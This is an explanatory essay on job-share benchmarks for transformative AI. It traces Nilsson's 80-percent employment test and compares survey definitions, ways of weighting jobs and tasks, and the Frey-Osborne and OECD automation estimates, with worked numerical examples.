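# Job-share benchmarks for transformative AI: when will AI do a given fraction of jobs as well as people?

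## Nilsson's employment test and the terms needed to discuss it

A job-share benchmark is the point at which artificial intelligence (AI) can do a stated fraction of human jobs at least as well as people. Forecasters find such benchmarks useful because "human-level AI" has no agreed meaning, whereas anyone can list and count jobs. The best-known version comes from Nils Nilsson, a Stanford computer scientist and one of the field's founding researchers. In 2005 he proposed measuring progress toward human-level AI by the fraction of paid jobs that machines can perform acceptably. He called this the employment test, and some years later he added a figure of 80 percent and three dates.

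The figure and the dates come from an exchange with Alexander Kruel, who was e-mailing AI researchers to ask what they thought of the technology's risks. Kruel asked by what year Nilsson would assign a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance to the development of "roughly human-level machine intelligence". Nilsson objected that human intelligence has many components and that each would need its own date. Machines, he said, were already better than people at chess, at symbolic integration in calculus and on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, and probably better than many translators. He instead considered when AI will match or outdo people at "around 80%" of the many jobs that humans do, and gave 2030 for a 10 percent chance, 2050 for 50 percent and 2100 for 90 percent.

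Kruel had asked his experts to assume no wars, no disasters and favourable political and economic development, so Nilsson's median of 2050 depends on those assumptions. People who repeat his dates tend to leave this out. His probability is also spread unevenly over time. It rises 40 points between 2030 and 2050 (2 points a year) and another 40 over the next fifty years (0.8 points a year). The remaining 10% covers dates after 2100 and "never".

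Nilsson wrote his reply on or after 7 October 2011, because in it he recommends an article posted that day. Gyrodiot (2020), in *XiXiDu's AI Risk Interview Series*, dates the series to 2011–2013 and reproduces the e-mail in which Kruel described the project as an informal interview for a community blog. According to AI Impacts' *Kruel AI Interviews* (2014), Kruel interviewed 37 experts, and 20 of them gave all three dates, with medians of 2025, 2035 and 2070.

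Nilsson's dates are later than the medians at every point, by 5, 15 and 30 years, but it is unclear from these numbers how much of the gap comes from his view of the pace of AI and how much from his having chosen a broader question. In the later wording of the series, Kruel asked about AI roughly as good as humans at science, mathematics, engineering and programming, and a machine could meet that description without being able to wash a dish. Others declined to give dates. Hector Levesque, who works on knowledge representation, had "no idea", and Peter Bentley of University College London called human-level intelligence "a largely meaningless phrase". Nilsson's rewording offers an answer to Bentley's complaint, because it replaces the phrase with something countable.

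### The 2005 essay

Nilsson had first set out the test in *AI Magazine*, in an essay with the title "Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!". He offered it as a replacement for the Turing test, in which a machine passes if judges who converse with it take it for a human being. MIRI, in *What is AGI?* (2013), describes one demanding version, for the largest Loebner Prize: the program would have to fool half the judges over thirty minutes of free conversation, with sound and pictures as well as text. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI; AGI, artificial general intelligence, is its term for what Nilsson called human-level AI.)

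Dissatisfaction with the Turing test was common by then. *If Not Turing's Test, Then What?* (Cohen, 2005), in the same issue of the magazine, listed the usual complaints that the test was too behavioural, too focused on language and symbols, and out of touch with the physical world. In the central passage of his argument, reprinted in the Foresight Institute's *robo habilis*, Nilsson reasoned that machines with true human-level intelligence should be able to do many of the things humans can do, and that these things include the jobs people hold. On that reasoning, a conversation tests very few of the relevant abilities. It also yields only a pass or a fail, and Nilsson wanted a measure that could rise by degrees. He proposed "the fraction of these jobs that can be acceptably performed by machines".

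Nilsson took the jobs from America's Job Bank, an employment listing, and printed a sample of 22 entries. He showed the same sample three years later in a Stanford lecture, *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence & Cognitive Science* (Nilsson, 2008), where he put the full list at more than 1,500 jobs. The sample includes a computer programmer, a paralegal, a geographer and a marriage counsellor, as well as a dishwasher, a roofer's helper, a home health aide and a hand packer. By a rough count, at least eight of the 22 are mainly manual. Using an outside list matters because researchers who pick their own tasks will naturally pick those that suit their methods, and nobody compiled America's Job Bank with AI in mind. The Foresight Institute points out that the entry for maids and cleaners alone includes walking into an unfamiliar house and making coffee, a well-known challenge for robots.

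Nilsson expected colleagues to protest that the test was far too difficult. He replied that humans do all of those things, and asked what else human-level AI could mean. That is a good answer to someone who wants to call a chess program intelligent, but no single human does all of those jobs. MIRI calls the test a bit "unfair" for that reason, though it adds that many unusually skilled people could probably qualify for nearly every job on a long list if they had a whole lifetime to train for each skill, and that a machine with near-perfect memory and no need for sleep could train much faster. The employment test is therefore best read as comparing machines with a workforce. Nilsson may have seen it this way himself, since he used the test as his measure of *superhuman* intelligence when Kruel asked how quickly a human-level AI might improve itself to a massively superhuman level.

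The essay leaves open how to establish that a machine does a job acceptably. MIRI suggested a canonical list of economically important jobs with a vocational exam for each, such as the written and driving exams for an American commercial driver's licence. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, has tried something close to this on a small scale. In two pilot studies in *AI and the Future of Skills, Volume 2*, experts judged how AI would fare on 13 tasks drawn from certification and licensing tests in six occupations. They rated it capable at basic reasoning and language and weak at nuanced or physically intricate work. They also complained that the task descriptions were ambiguous and that AI and human skills were hard to compare. The experts gave only opinions, since no AI took the tests, and six occupations are a very small part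 of a list of 1,500.

### One teachable system or a thousand special ones

In the essay's abstract, Nilsson also argues for building "general-purpose, educable systems" that people can teach to do any of these jobs, rather than a special-purpose system for each. He would start with a system that has minimal, though still extensive, built-in abilities, which must include the ability to improve through learning.

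*Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012), which takes Nilsson's statement as the practical goal for its whole field, gives an example that illustrates his reason. IBM's Watson had beaten two champions at *Jeopardy!* in 2011. According to the paper, moving its technology to insurance or call-centre work would require engineers to reprogram much of it and people to score new data by hand. For a list of 1,500 jobs, that means something like 1,500 engineering projects, plus another whenever a new occupation appears. A teachable system needs one such project and then a great deal of instruction. The idea goes back to Alan Turing, and Nilsson opened his 2008 lecture with Turing's remark that a single universal machine removes the need for "an infinity of different machines doing different jobs". However, Nilsson was less committed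 to teachable systems in the lecture than in the essay. He presented the education of child-like programs as one of six approaches and told his audience to wait and see which would succeed.

The fraction of jobs done does not reflect this preference. Engineers would reach 80 percent whether they built 1,200 separate programs and robots, each good at one job on the list, or a single system that had learned all 1,200. The first case is plausible. Driving seemed for decades to require general intelligence, yet Google's driverless car relied on what MIRI calls "cheats", including a precise map of almost every road the car might use. So a rising share of jobs is evidence of general ability only if we also know how much new engineering each additional job took.

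### Where the 80 percent comes from

Nilsson didn't explain to Kruel how he arrived at the figure. He warned that his answers were "maybe hasty", and he wrote "around 80%", so he was probably choosing a round number.

Nilsson's earlier writing gives no basis for the 80 percent figure either. In the passage of his 2005 essay that defines the test, he proposes a fraction to track but sets no pass mark. In the abstract he claims that real human-level AI would imply that "most of the tasks that humans perform for pay" could be automated, but "most" could mean 51 percent or 95. In the slides of his 2008 lecture, he places the employment test beside the Turing test, shows the 22 jobs and asks whether machines could do them, again without a threshold. He probably chose 80 percent for the occasion, as a numerical version of "most", so that a question about dates would have a definite answer. A forecast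 needs some threshold, and a round number works as well as any. But that is no reason to treat 80 percent as a finding about where human-level intelligence begins, or to assume that something special happens to AI or the economy as the share passes from 79 to 81.

The required standard of performance also changed between the essay and the interview. In the 2005 essay, machines had to do the jobs "acceptably", whereas in the interview with Kruel they had to do them as well as humans or better. The three dates apply to the stricter standard. A proofreading program that catches enough errors to satisfy some publishers might meet the first standard but not the second.

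### Jobs, occupations and tasks

Nilsson used "job" loosely, but much of the later literature depends on distinguishing jobs, occupations and tasks. A job is one person's post, such as that of a particular paralegal at a particular law firm. An occupation is a class of similar jobs, such as paralegals in general. A task is one of the activities that make up an occupation, such as drafting a contract in paralegal work. Nilsson's list is a list of occupations in these terms, although he speaks of jobs throughout, and his abstract moves from "tasks" to "jobs" within two sentences. This looseness does no harm in an essay about the ambitions of AI, but it matters when someone wants to compute a percentage, because 80 percent of tasks, 80 percent of occupations and 80 percent of jobs are three different quantities.

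Most attempts to compute one start from O\*NET, the US government's database of occupations, which lists the tasks, skills and work activities of each. The tasks listed for paralegals, for instance, include preparing legal documents and organising exhibits before a trial. Nilsson's own list seems to be connected to O\*NET too, since the file name he gave as his source in 2008 refers to O\*NET job codes.

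### Transformative AI

Transformative AI is AI that causes a change comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, proposed this definition in 2016. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that defeated the world chess champion Garry Kasparov, was a landmark in AI but does not qualify, because it changed little outside chess.

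Karnofsky defines transformative AI by its consequences, while Nilsson's question concerns abilities, and neither milestone strictly implies the other. An AI that could do only scientific research, but did it well enough to multiply the pace of invention, might transform the world while still being unable to do most jobs. Machines might also become able to do 80 percent of jobs but cost so much to run that hardly anyone used them. Anyone who uses a share of jobs to date transformative AI is therefore assuming that AI with that much ability would transform the world fairly soon.

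### Feasibility and adoption

Feasibility is whether AI could do the work, and adoption is whether employers use it to do so. AI Impacts, a project that collects evidence about the future of AI, tells readers to consider feasibility when they judge whether a machine is at human level. It uses jury service as an example. A court may insist on human jurors however well a machine weighs evidence, so that requirement is not evidence about the machine's ability.

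Nilsson eventually took the same position. He began by requiring that programs be able to perform the jobs humans ordinarily perform. Later in the essay, in a passage that MIRI quotes, he wrote that one can "finesse" whether the jobs are actually automated and test "whether or not we have the capability to automate them". Part of his reason was that many of today's jobs will vanish anyway, as the manufacture of buggy whips did. If the test measured actual replacement, it would be unclear whether a job that disappeared because customers stopped wanting the product should count as taken by machines or be dropped from the list.

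Because of this choice, employment statistics cannot settle whether AI has passed the benchmark. Paralegals may keep their jobs for years after software could do the work, because firms are slow to change or clients want a person to hold responsible. The Foresight Institute uses David Ricardo's law of comparative advantage to argue that people could remain employed even in the long run. Under this law, two parties gain from trade as long as their relative abilities differ, even when one of them is better at everything. By that reasoning, people would still have something worth selling if machines outdid them at every job. But the law does not guarantee that they could earn a living from it, and the economist Robin Hanson, whom the institute quotes, thinks it plausible that machines will eventually do almost all jobs for less than a human needs to survive.

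## What must be specified before a share of jobs can be counted

Employment statistics cannot show whether AI has passed a job-share benchmark, so someone has to count the jobs that AI could do. They must first decide what a job is, how much weight each job gets, which people the AI has to match, and in which year. Nilsson did not specify these in his reply to Kruel. The same AI can score anywhere from zero to well over half, depending on these choices.

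### Jobs on a list and jobs that people hold

Readers who commented under Nilsson's interview saw that the share depends on what counts as a job and how jobs are weighted. On an uncharitable reading, "jobs" could include holding a door open, and existing computers might already do 80 percent of them. Limiting the list to full-time paid work rules that out but doesn't settle the weights. If every kind of job counts equally, and even one person earns a living by flossing horses' teeth, that job counts as much as retail sales. If each kind is weighted by the number of people who do it, flossing horses' teeth barely affects the total. An AI could pass one of these tests and fail the other. The commenters also noticed that weighting by headcount is a problem because headcounts change as machines take over jobs.

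It is unclear whether Nilsson meant 80 percent of job titles or 80 percent of posts. He drew on a list of job titles, and a percentage of that list counts each title equally, however few people hold it. But he also spoke to Kruel of the "many, many jobs that humans do", which sounds more like posts than titles.

Counting titles equally is still common. Walsh (2017), in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, asked three groups which of 70 O\*NET occupations were at risk of automation within two decades. Robotics experts picked 29.0 on average (41 percent of the list), AI experts 31.1 (44 percent) and readers of a news website 36.5 (52 percent). These percentages give large and small occupations the same weight, so they are not shares of employment. The 70 occupations come from an earlier Oxford study whose organisers had kept only those they could classify with confidence,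 so they are not a random sample.

One can also count tasks. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, surveyed people at three AI conferences in 2018 about "human tasks", meaning all the unique tasks that people then did for pay. They preferred tasks because an AI might do half of what a lawyer does without replacing the lawyer. But because each unique task counts once, answering e-mail, which is part of many occupations, counts the same as tuning a harpsichord, which few people do. The total also depends on how finely the tasks are divided. If "preparing legal documents" becomes ten separate tasks, the share that AI can do will change even though the work is the same. Weighting tasks by working time removes most of this problem, because splitting a task also splits its hours.

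### One AI in an economy of five occupations

An example with invented numbers shows how far the answers can differ. Coverage is the share of an occupation's tasks, weighted by working time, that AI can do as well as the people now doing them. Consider an economy of 100 workers:

| Occupation | Workers | Annual wage | Total wages | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support clerks | 30 | $40,000 | $1.2 million | 90% |
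| Software developers | 10 | $120,000 | $1.2 million | 95% |
| Nurses | 20 | $80,000 | $1.6 million | 40% |
| Warehouse workers | 30 | $40,000 | $1.2 million | 20% |
| Managers | 10 | $150,000 | $1.5 million | 60% |

The same AI on the same day can score anywhere from 0 to 59.7 percent, depending on how the share is counted. If AI must do every task of a job before the job counts, the share is 0 percent, because no occupation has full coverage. If 90 percent coverage is enough, the clerks and the developers count. They are 40 of the 100 workers but earn $2.4 million of the $6.7 million in wages, so the share is 40 percent by headcount and 36 percent by wage bill. Counting tasks instead of jobs means multiplying each occupation's workers by its coverage, which gives 27 + 9.5 + 8 + 6 + 6, or 56.5 percent. The same sum with wages in place of workers gives $4.0 million out of $6.7 million, or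 59.7 percent.

Other requirements give other scores:

| Coverage a job needs in order to count | Share of workers | Share of wages |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 100% | 100% |
| 40% | 70% | 82% |
| 60% | 50% | 58% |
| 90% | 40% | 36% |
| 95% | 10% | 18% |
| 100% | 0% | 0% |

Wage-bill weighting, which counts each occupation by the total wages paid in it, gives the higher score at 40, 60 and 95 percent but the lower one at 90 percent. Which set of weights is stricter therefore depends on which occupations lie above the threshold.

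The two task figures are averages of these columns over every possible requirement from 0 to 100 percent. Let occupation *i* have weight *w*ᵢ (its share of workers or of wages) and coverage *a*ᵢ. The share of jobs at a required coverage *c* is then

S(*c*) = the sum of *w*ᵢ over all occupations with *a*ᵢ ≥ *c*,

and the area under S(*c*) between *c* = 0 and *c* = 1 equals Σ *w*ᵢ*a*ᵢ, which is the share of tasks. For workers, that area is 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 70 + 0.2 × 50 + 0.3 × 40 + 0.05 × 10 = 56.5 percent. One therefore cannot work back from a share of tasks to a share of jobs. An AI that did 56.5 percent of the work in each of the five occupations would have the same task score as this one, yet at a requirement of 90 percent it would do no jobs at all.

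The right weights depend on the question. Headcount shows how many people do work that AI could do. The wage bill is better for judging economic effects, because wages roughly indicate what the work is worth to those who pay for it. There is a case for counting occupations equally for Nilsson's original purpose of measuring the breadth of machine ability, since a rare job can test an ability as well as a common one.

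The difference grows when the count covers the whole world, because counting by wage bill gives one worker on $80,000 the same weight as twenty on $4,000. Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the AI Hype*, a report for European policymakers, mentions a definition of transformative AI that uses both measures, requiring a majority of the world's full-time jobs "and/or" over half of world wages. In the five-occupation economy, if jobs count at 60 percent coverage, AI does 58 percent of them by wages but exactly half by headcount. That meets the definition if it is read with "or", but not if it is read with "and", because exactly half is not a majority.

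### Whom the AI has to match, and at what price

In *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2025) report a poll of AI experts that they ran in 2012 and 2013. They asked about a machine that could carry out "most human professions at least as well as a typical human" (wording from AI Impacts' *Müller and Bostrom AI Progress Poll*). Walsh later reused this definition. Read literally, it sets a very low bar, because the typical human cannot remove an appendix or land an airliner. Müller and Bostrom presumably meant a typical member of each profession, but respondents could have read it either way. Gruetzemacher and colleagues also used "a typical human" as their standard, so their survey has the same ambiguity.

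The blog essay *Beyond the Turing Test* gives a better answer by comparing AI with the people who now do the task at work. They are usually better at it than the average person, since people tend to choose work they are good at and improve with practice. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, sets a higher standard in *AGI*, where the term means AI that can take over nearly all non-physical work and do it as well as an expert would, even on complex projects that run for months. Google DeepMind has proposed a scale that makes such standards explicit. As summarised by Convergence Analysis, a research group that studies AI scenarios, a "competent" system does better than at least 50 percent of skilled adults, an "expert" one better than 90 percent and a "virtuoso" better than 99 percent. A share of jobs would be much more informative if it were stated with one of these levels.

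Nilsson required only quality, but the two milestones in a 2016 survey of machine-learning researchers, described by AI Impacts, also consider price. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) arrives when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and full automation of labor (FAOL) arrives when they can do the same for every occupation. Müller and Bostrom, and later Walsh, used the name "high-level machine intelligence" for their much weaker milestone, so dates for "HLMI" from different surveys are not comparable. The median answers for HLMI and FAOL were 75 years apart, even though occupations consist of tasks and Gruetzemacher and colleagues call the two questions logically equivalent. This shows how much the choice of unit sways people's answers even when it should make no difference.

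A price condition can change the score a lot. Suppose running the AI long enough to do one worker's yearly work costs $60,000 in every occupation. The AI is then cheaper than a developer but more expensive than a clerk. At a requirement of 90 percent coverage, adding the price condition lowers its score from 40 to 10 percent of workers, and from 36 to 18 percent of wages, although its abilities have not changed. AI therefore passes more easily in well-paid jobs, and the date at which it passes depends on the cost of computing. *Beyond the Turing Test* allows that speed and low cost may also let AI displace some workers before it has matched them, though its author guesses that quick, cheap and poor work will win out in relatively few jobs.

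### Which year's jobs

The same five occupations illustrate the commenters' point about shifting headcounts. If employers replace 27 of the 30 clerks with AI, and those 27 people find no other work, 73 workers remain. Of these, 13 (the last three clerks and the ten developers) are in occupations with at least 90 percent coverage. The score falls from 40 percent to 18 because AI succeeded at the clerks' work. Falling wages have a similar effect. If all the clerks keep their posts but competition from AI halves their pay, the share by wage bill drops from 36 percent to 30. With current weights, a benchmark of 80 percent might never be reached, however good AI became, because people would keep leaving the jobs that AI can do.

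An analyst can avoid this by fixing the weights in a reference year, much as statisticians price the same basket of goods from one year to the next. But the list of jobs then becomes outdated. Nilsson expected many jobs to disappear, and a machine in 2050 should probably not get much credit for being able to do jobs that nobody has held since 2005. Fixing the list of occupations also doesn't fix what people do in them. Scholl and Hanson (2019) found in *Testing The Automation Revolution Hypothesis* that the features of American jobs became more suitable for automation between 1999 and 2019. It seems best to compute the share twice, once with the weights of the reference year and once with current ones. A large gap between the two results would be evidence that the mix of jobs has changed.

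Nilsson gave no reference year, so "these jobs" could mean the jobs of 2011, when he wrote, or those of whatever year the AI arrives. Gruetzemacher and colleagues were more specific. They asked about tasks that people were "currently" paid to do, which means even the longest forecasts refer to the work of 2018.

### Systems, adoption and jobs reserved for people

A benchmark must specify whether one general system has to do all the jobs or many specialized systems can divide them. Gruetzemacher and colleagues asked their respondents about both versions. In the first, a single "broadly capable" algorithm had to achieve a wide variety of tasks, while in the second, AI systems could do a given percentage of tasks collectively. The median respondent put 90 percent of tasks 32.5 years away for the single system and 25 years away for the collection. For 99 percent of tasks, the two medians were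 the same. This makes some sense, because a collection that could do nearly everything would need to handle so much variety that it might not differ much from a general system.

Nilsson chose feasibility over adoption, but later definitions often blur the two. Gruetzemacher and colleagues define transformative AI as AI that transforms society by "replacing humans" for at least half of economically useful work, which sounds like adoption, but in their survey they ask what would be feasible. *Beyond the Turing Test* deliberately uses adoption, defining human-level performance at a task as the level at which employers no longer pay people to do it. This definition captures quality, price and reliability in one observable fact, though the paper acknowledges that the fact arrives late. A person may go on doing a task because it belongs to a larger job, because the employer distrusts the machine,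 or because the law requires a licence. Some definitions do not count jobs at all. METR mentions proposals to declare AGI at $100 billion in profits or at 10 percent growth in world output.

An analyst needs a separate rule for jobs that require a human, such as juror, which was AI Impacts' example, or priest or professional footballer. Suppose that 10 in every 100 jobs require a human, and that AI can do 76 of the other 90. An analyst who leaves the 10 out of the count will report 84 percent. One who counts them as jobs that AI cannot do will report 76 percent. If AI could weigh evidence and write sermons as well as anyone, an analyst who judged ability alone might count all 10 as jobs that AI can do and report 86 percent. Nilsson's benchmark is 80 percent, so AI would meet it under the first and third rules but not the second.

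### The Economic Turing Test

Benjamin Mann, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, described a benchmark in July 2025 that makes several of these choices at once. According to the transcript *Anthropic’s Benjamin Mann* (2025), he called it the Economic Turing Test and said he had not come up with it himself. An employer takes on an agent for a month or three months to do a particular job. If the employer then decides to hire the agent, and it turns out to be a machine, the machine has passed for that role. To extend the test to the whole economy, Mann uses a "market basket" of jobs, modeled on the one economists use to measure inflation. He says transformative AI has arrived once AI can pass for about "50% of money-weighted jobs".

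The page for the original podcast, Lenny's Newsletter's *Anthropic co-founder on quitting OpenAI, AGI predictions, $100M talent wars, 20% unemployment*, calls this a test for AGI. Mann said he finds "AGI" a loaded term and prefers "transformative AI", because he is interested in whether AI changes society and the economy, not whether it can do everything people do. However, his test still measures ability. He expects huge effects on output and employment to follow, but slowly, because institutions are "sticky".

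The test is attractive because employers already make this judgement about people. The standard is whatever gets someone hired, so nobody has to choose between the typical worker and the expert. A trial of one to three months is also long enough to reveal failures that an examination would miss, such as forgetting what a client wanted in the first week. The test handles cost less well. An employer who believes the candidate is human will assume a human salary, so an AI that costs ten times as much to run can still pass. The employer can also be unaware that the candidate is an AI only if the job is done remotely, so it is unclear how the basket of jobs can include nursing and warehouse work.

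In the five-occupation economy, whether AI counts as transformative depends on how much of a job employers require an agent to cover. If they require 90 percent, AI qualifies for jobs that make up 36 percent of the wage bill, which is below Mann's threshold of half. If they require only 60 percent, that share rises to 58 percent and AI counts as transformative.

### The definitions side by side

OpenAI's 2018 charter, as quoted by METR, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

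| Definition | What it counts | Standard | Share | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nilsson's benchmark | Jobs | As well as humans or better | About 80% | Titles or headcount; which humans; price; year; one system or many |
| Müller and Bostrom; Walsh | Professions | At least as well as a typical human | "Most" | Whether manual jobs are professions; weights; typical person or typical professional; price; year |
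| Gruetzemacher and colleagues | Unique paid tasks of 2018 | At or above a typical human | 50%, 90% and 99% | Weights; how finely to divide tasks; price |
| FAOL | Occupations | Better and more cheaply than human workers | 100% | Which year's occupations; which workers; one system or many |
| OpenAI's charter | Economically valuable work | Outperforms humans | "Most" | Unit; how to measure value; which humans; price; year |
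| Mann's Economic Turing Test | Jobs, weighted by money | An employer would hire it after a trial | About 50% | Which jobs are in the basket, and where; running cost; jobs that need a body; one system or many |

Averaging forecasts made under these headings therefore mixes quite different events. "Most" is the vaguest threshold because it gives no figure. OpenAI's definition also leaves out the unit and the weights, so two people could agree on every fact about an AI and still disagree about whether it is AGI. By contrast, FAOL is the only definition in the table that needs no weights, because it requires AI to do every occupation.

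### Whether to set the threshold below 100 percent

That is an advantage of 100 percent, but a single occupation can then delay the milestone indefinitely. The job of horse-flosser could do so, and so could that of juror, unless a special rule excluded jobs like it. Some experts also think AI will never be able to do the last few tasks. Of the 164 people who completed the survey by Gruetzemacher and colleagues, 15 gave answers that amounted to "never" for 99 percent of tasks, but only 5 did so for 50 percent. A milestone that some forecasters consider impossible is a poor way to find out when they expect large changes.

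The other argument for a lower figure is that large changes would probably come well before AI can do every job. Mann assumes this when he sets his threshold at half. Convergence Analysis, however, cites the researcher Ben Garfinkel, who suggests "near-complete automation" as the sign that AI has revolutionised society, and notes that surveys commonly use thresholds between 80 and 100 percent. The two sides disagree about whether the work that AI still cannot do would hold back everything else. If it would, reaching 80 percent would leave society much further from a transformation than the figure implies.

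There is also a case against choosing any single threshold. The forecast date depends heavily on which threshold is chosen. In the survey by Gruetzemacher and colleagues, the median forecast for a collection of systems went from 10 years for half of all tasks to 25 for 90 percent and 50 for 99 percent. Equal shares of jobs can also consist of very different work. In the five-occupation economy, an AI that could do all the clerks' jobs and one that could do all the developers' and nurses' jobs would each have reached 30 percent of workers. But the clerks earn 18 percent of the wages, while the developers and nurses together earn 42 percent, and unlimited software development and nursing would probably change an economy much more than unlimited customer support.

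Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, object to a single line from the side of the consequences. They hold that a change is transformative if it is practically irreversible, so that even a motivated group with the will, knowledge and resources could not undo it. Such changes then differ in breadth and in how extreme they are, which gives three levels:

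- **Narrowly transformative AI** irreversibly changes one domain, as nuclear weapons changed warfare.
- **Transformative AI** changes most important aspects of life, as electricity and the internal combustion engine did.
- **Radically transformative AI** alters the measures of human progress and well-being themselves, on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution.

Karnofsky's definition of transformative AI, with its comparison to those two revolutions, corresponds to the radical level.

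A share of jobs is a better benchmark for the radical level than for the narrow one. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone think the radical level would most likely come from AI that can perform the majority of economically relevant tasks, whether as many separate services or as a single system, so a job-share benchmark measures roughly the right thing there. It is close to useless for the narrow level, because an AI could bring about a change at that level while being able to do almost no jobs as well as people. Their examples are swarms of autonomous weapons and surveillance that permanently strengthens states against their citizens, and they think existing AI is enough for changes of this kind if governments use it widely enough. Convergence Analysis adds the case of a malicious actor who uses AI to design and spread an extremely deadly virus.

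One response is to track several thresholds, as Gruetzemacher and colleagues did with 50, 90 and 99 percent, and to treat the lower ones as early warnings of the higher. This works only if the levels of change arrive in order, which Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone regard as an open question. Steam power began as a useful technology and led to the industrial revolution, whereas nuclear weapons transformed warfare but did not directly lead to broader change. They also allow that a sudden technical advance could bring radical change with no lesser change before it.

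## Estimating coverage from lists of occupational tasks

The five-occupation example took the coverage of each occupation for granted. For a real economy someone has to estimate it several hundred times over, and most researchers begin with O\*NET's task lists. The calculation runs as follows:

1. Take the tasks that O\*NET lists for an occupation.
2. Rate each task from 0 to 1 according to what AI can do.
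3. Multiply each rating by the share of working time the task takes, and add up the results to get a score for the occupation.
4. Weight the occupations by employment or by total wages, and add up again.

Suppose support clerks spend 50 percent of their time answering written questions, 20 percent entering data, 20 percent calming angry callers and 10 percent training new staff. An analyst who rates these tasks 1, 1, 0.5 and 0 gets a score of 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.1 + 0, or 80 percent. An unweighted average of the ratings would give 62.5 percent. In general, if task *j* takes a share *t*ᵢⱼ of the time in occupation *i* and is rated *r*ᵢⱼ, the occupation's score is *a*ᵢ = Σⱼ *t*ᵢⱼ*r*ᵢⱼ. The score for the whole economy is Σ *w*ᵢ*a*ᵢ, with the same occupation weights *w*ᵢ as before.

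This score measures coverage only if a rating of 1 means that AI does the task as well as the people now doing it. Hardly anyone has rated tasks by that standard, because it would require testing AI on thousands of them. Researchers have instead rated whether engineers could automate a task, whether a language model would speed it up, or whether people already use a chatbot for it. Their percentages differ largely because they used these different criteria.

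### Frey and Osborne's 47 percent

The most famous estimate comes from *The Future of Employment* (Frey and Osborne, 2013), which put about 47 percent of US employment at high risk of automation, perhaps within a decade or two. It did not rate individual tasks. *Behind the headline number* (Coelli and Borland, 2019) describes its method in four stages.

Frey and Osborne had O\*NET data on 702 occupations and began with the 70 that Walsh later reused. At a workshop in Oxford in early 2013, they and a group of machine-learning experts looked over each description and asked whether state-of-the-art equipment could do the occupation's tasks, "conditional on the availability of big data". They gave an occupation a 1 if they judged that machines could do all of its tasks, in some cases after the tasks were simplified, and a 0 otherwise. 37 of the 70 got a 1. Three of the 70 resemble entries in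 Nilsson's printed sample. Of these, dishwashers and paralegals got a 1, and marriage and family therapists got a 0.

Next, Frey and Osborne picked nine O\*NET characteristics to represent three obstacles to automation. Finger dexterity, manual dexterity and cramped work spaces stood for perception and manipulation, originality and fine arts for creative intelligence, and four others, such as negotiation and persuasion, for social intelligence. They then trained a classifier, a statistical model that learns from labelled examples, on the 70 occupations and used it to compute a probability of full automation for all 702. Finally, they counted every worker in an occupation with a probability of at least 0.7 as at high risk.

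The 47 percent is therefore the share of workers whose occupations resemble, on nine characteristics, those that a workshop judged fully automatable in 2013, not a share of tasks. The cut-off of 0.7 is arbitrary, and Coelli and Borland show how much the estimate depends on it. They also replaced the classifier with a logit, a standard model for yes-or-no outcomes, and with a more flexible version of it.

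| Probability needed for "high risk" | Frey and Osborne's classifier | Standard logit | Flexible logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 64.2% | 57.5% | 56.8% |
| 0.70 | 48.2% | 53.9% | 55.0% |
| 0.90 | 31.2% | 37.6% | 51.2% |
| 0.95 | 16.7% | 30.5% | 46.5% |

(Their employment data leave out the self-employed, which may be why a cut-off of 0.7 gives 48.2 percent here and not 47.)

The labels are a bigger problem than the cut-off. The workshop gave accountants and auditors a 1, meaning automatable, although O\*NET's task list for them includes interviewing workers, conferring with company officials and developing record-keeping systems. The workshop also assumed that "big data" would be available, which leaves out the work of gathering it. Of the 13 professional and technical occupations it labelled automatable, 12 have average or higher O\*NET scores for getting information, and Coelli and Borland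 ask where the data would come from if not from the people in those jobs.

The results also contradict Frey and Osborne's argument that a need for dexterity makes a job harder to automate, because occupations that need more dexterity got higher probabilities of automation. The simpler models did not produce the expected pattern either, so Coelli and Borland suspect that the experts' labels are the problem. That seems right, since the experts labelled sewing machine operators, fast-food cooks and dishwashers as automatable, even though these jobs need dexterity.

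### Why another study found 9 percent

Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn objected that two people in one occupation may do different work. Their example, in the World Economic Forum's *A robot is coming for your job?* (2016), is bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks. Frey and Osborne gave these clerks a 98 percent risk of automation, but most of them do tasks that looked hard to automate, such as dealing with people face to face.

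The three economists used the OECD's survey of adult skills (PIAAC), which asks workers what they do in their jobs. They estimated how American workers' answers relate to Frey and Osborne's probabilities, and used that relation to predict each worker's risk. *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries* (2016) found that 9 percent of jobs were automatable on average across 21 countries. *Revisiting the Risk of Automation* (2017) reported that the figure for the United States falls from 38 to 9 percent, other things equal, when the calculation allows for the variety of tasks within occupations.

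On these numbers, predicting risk worker by worker accounts for 29 of the 38 percentage points between the 47% and 9% estimates, and other differences between the studies account for the remaining 9. Most people who cite the two estimates attribute the gap to variety within occupations, but Coelli and Borland argue that the lower figure is mainly due to a lack of detail in the PIAAC data. The data sort workers into only 39 broad occupation groups and cover a fixed set of tasks, so a model built on them can't properly separate high-risk from low-risk occupations within a group.

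Lost detail can lower the count of workers at high risk. Suppose a group consists of two equally large occupations, one with an automation probability of 0.95 and the other with 0.15, and the cut-off for high risk is 0.7. By occupation, half the workers are at high risk. If the survey data don't distinguish the two occupations, the model will predict about 0.55 for everyone, and nobody will be at high risk, although the average risk and the workers' tasks are unchanged. Real variety among workers can also pull predictions towards the middle, so we can't tell from the share above a cut-off which of the two lowered it. The form of the model adds to the effect. Frey and Osborne fitted theirs to labels of 0 and 1, which pushes predictions towards the extremes, whereas Arntz and her co-authors fitted theirs to probabilities, which include values in between.

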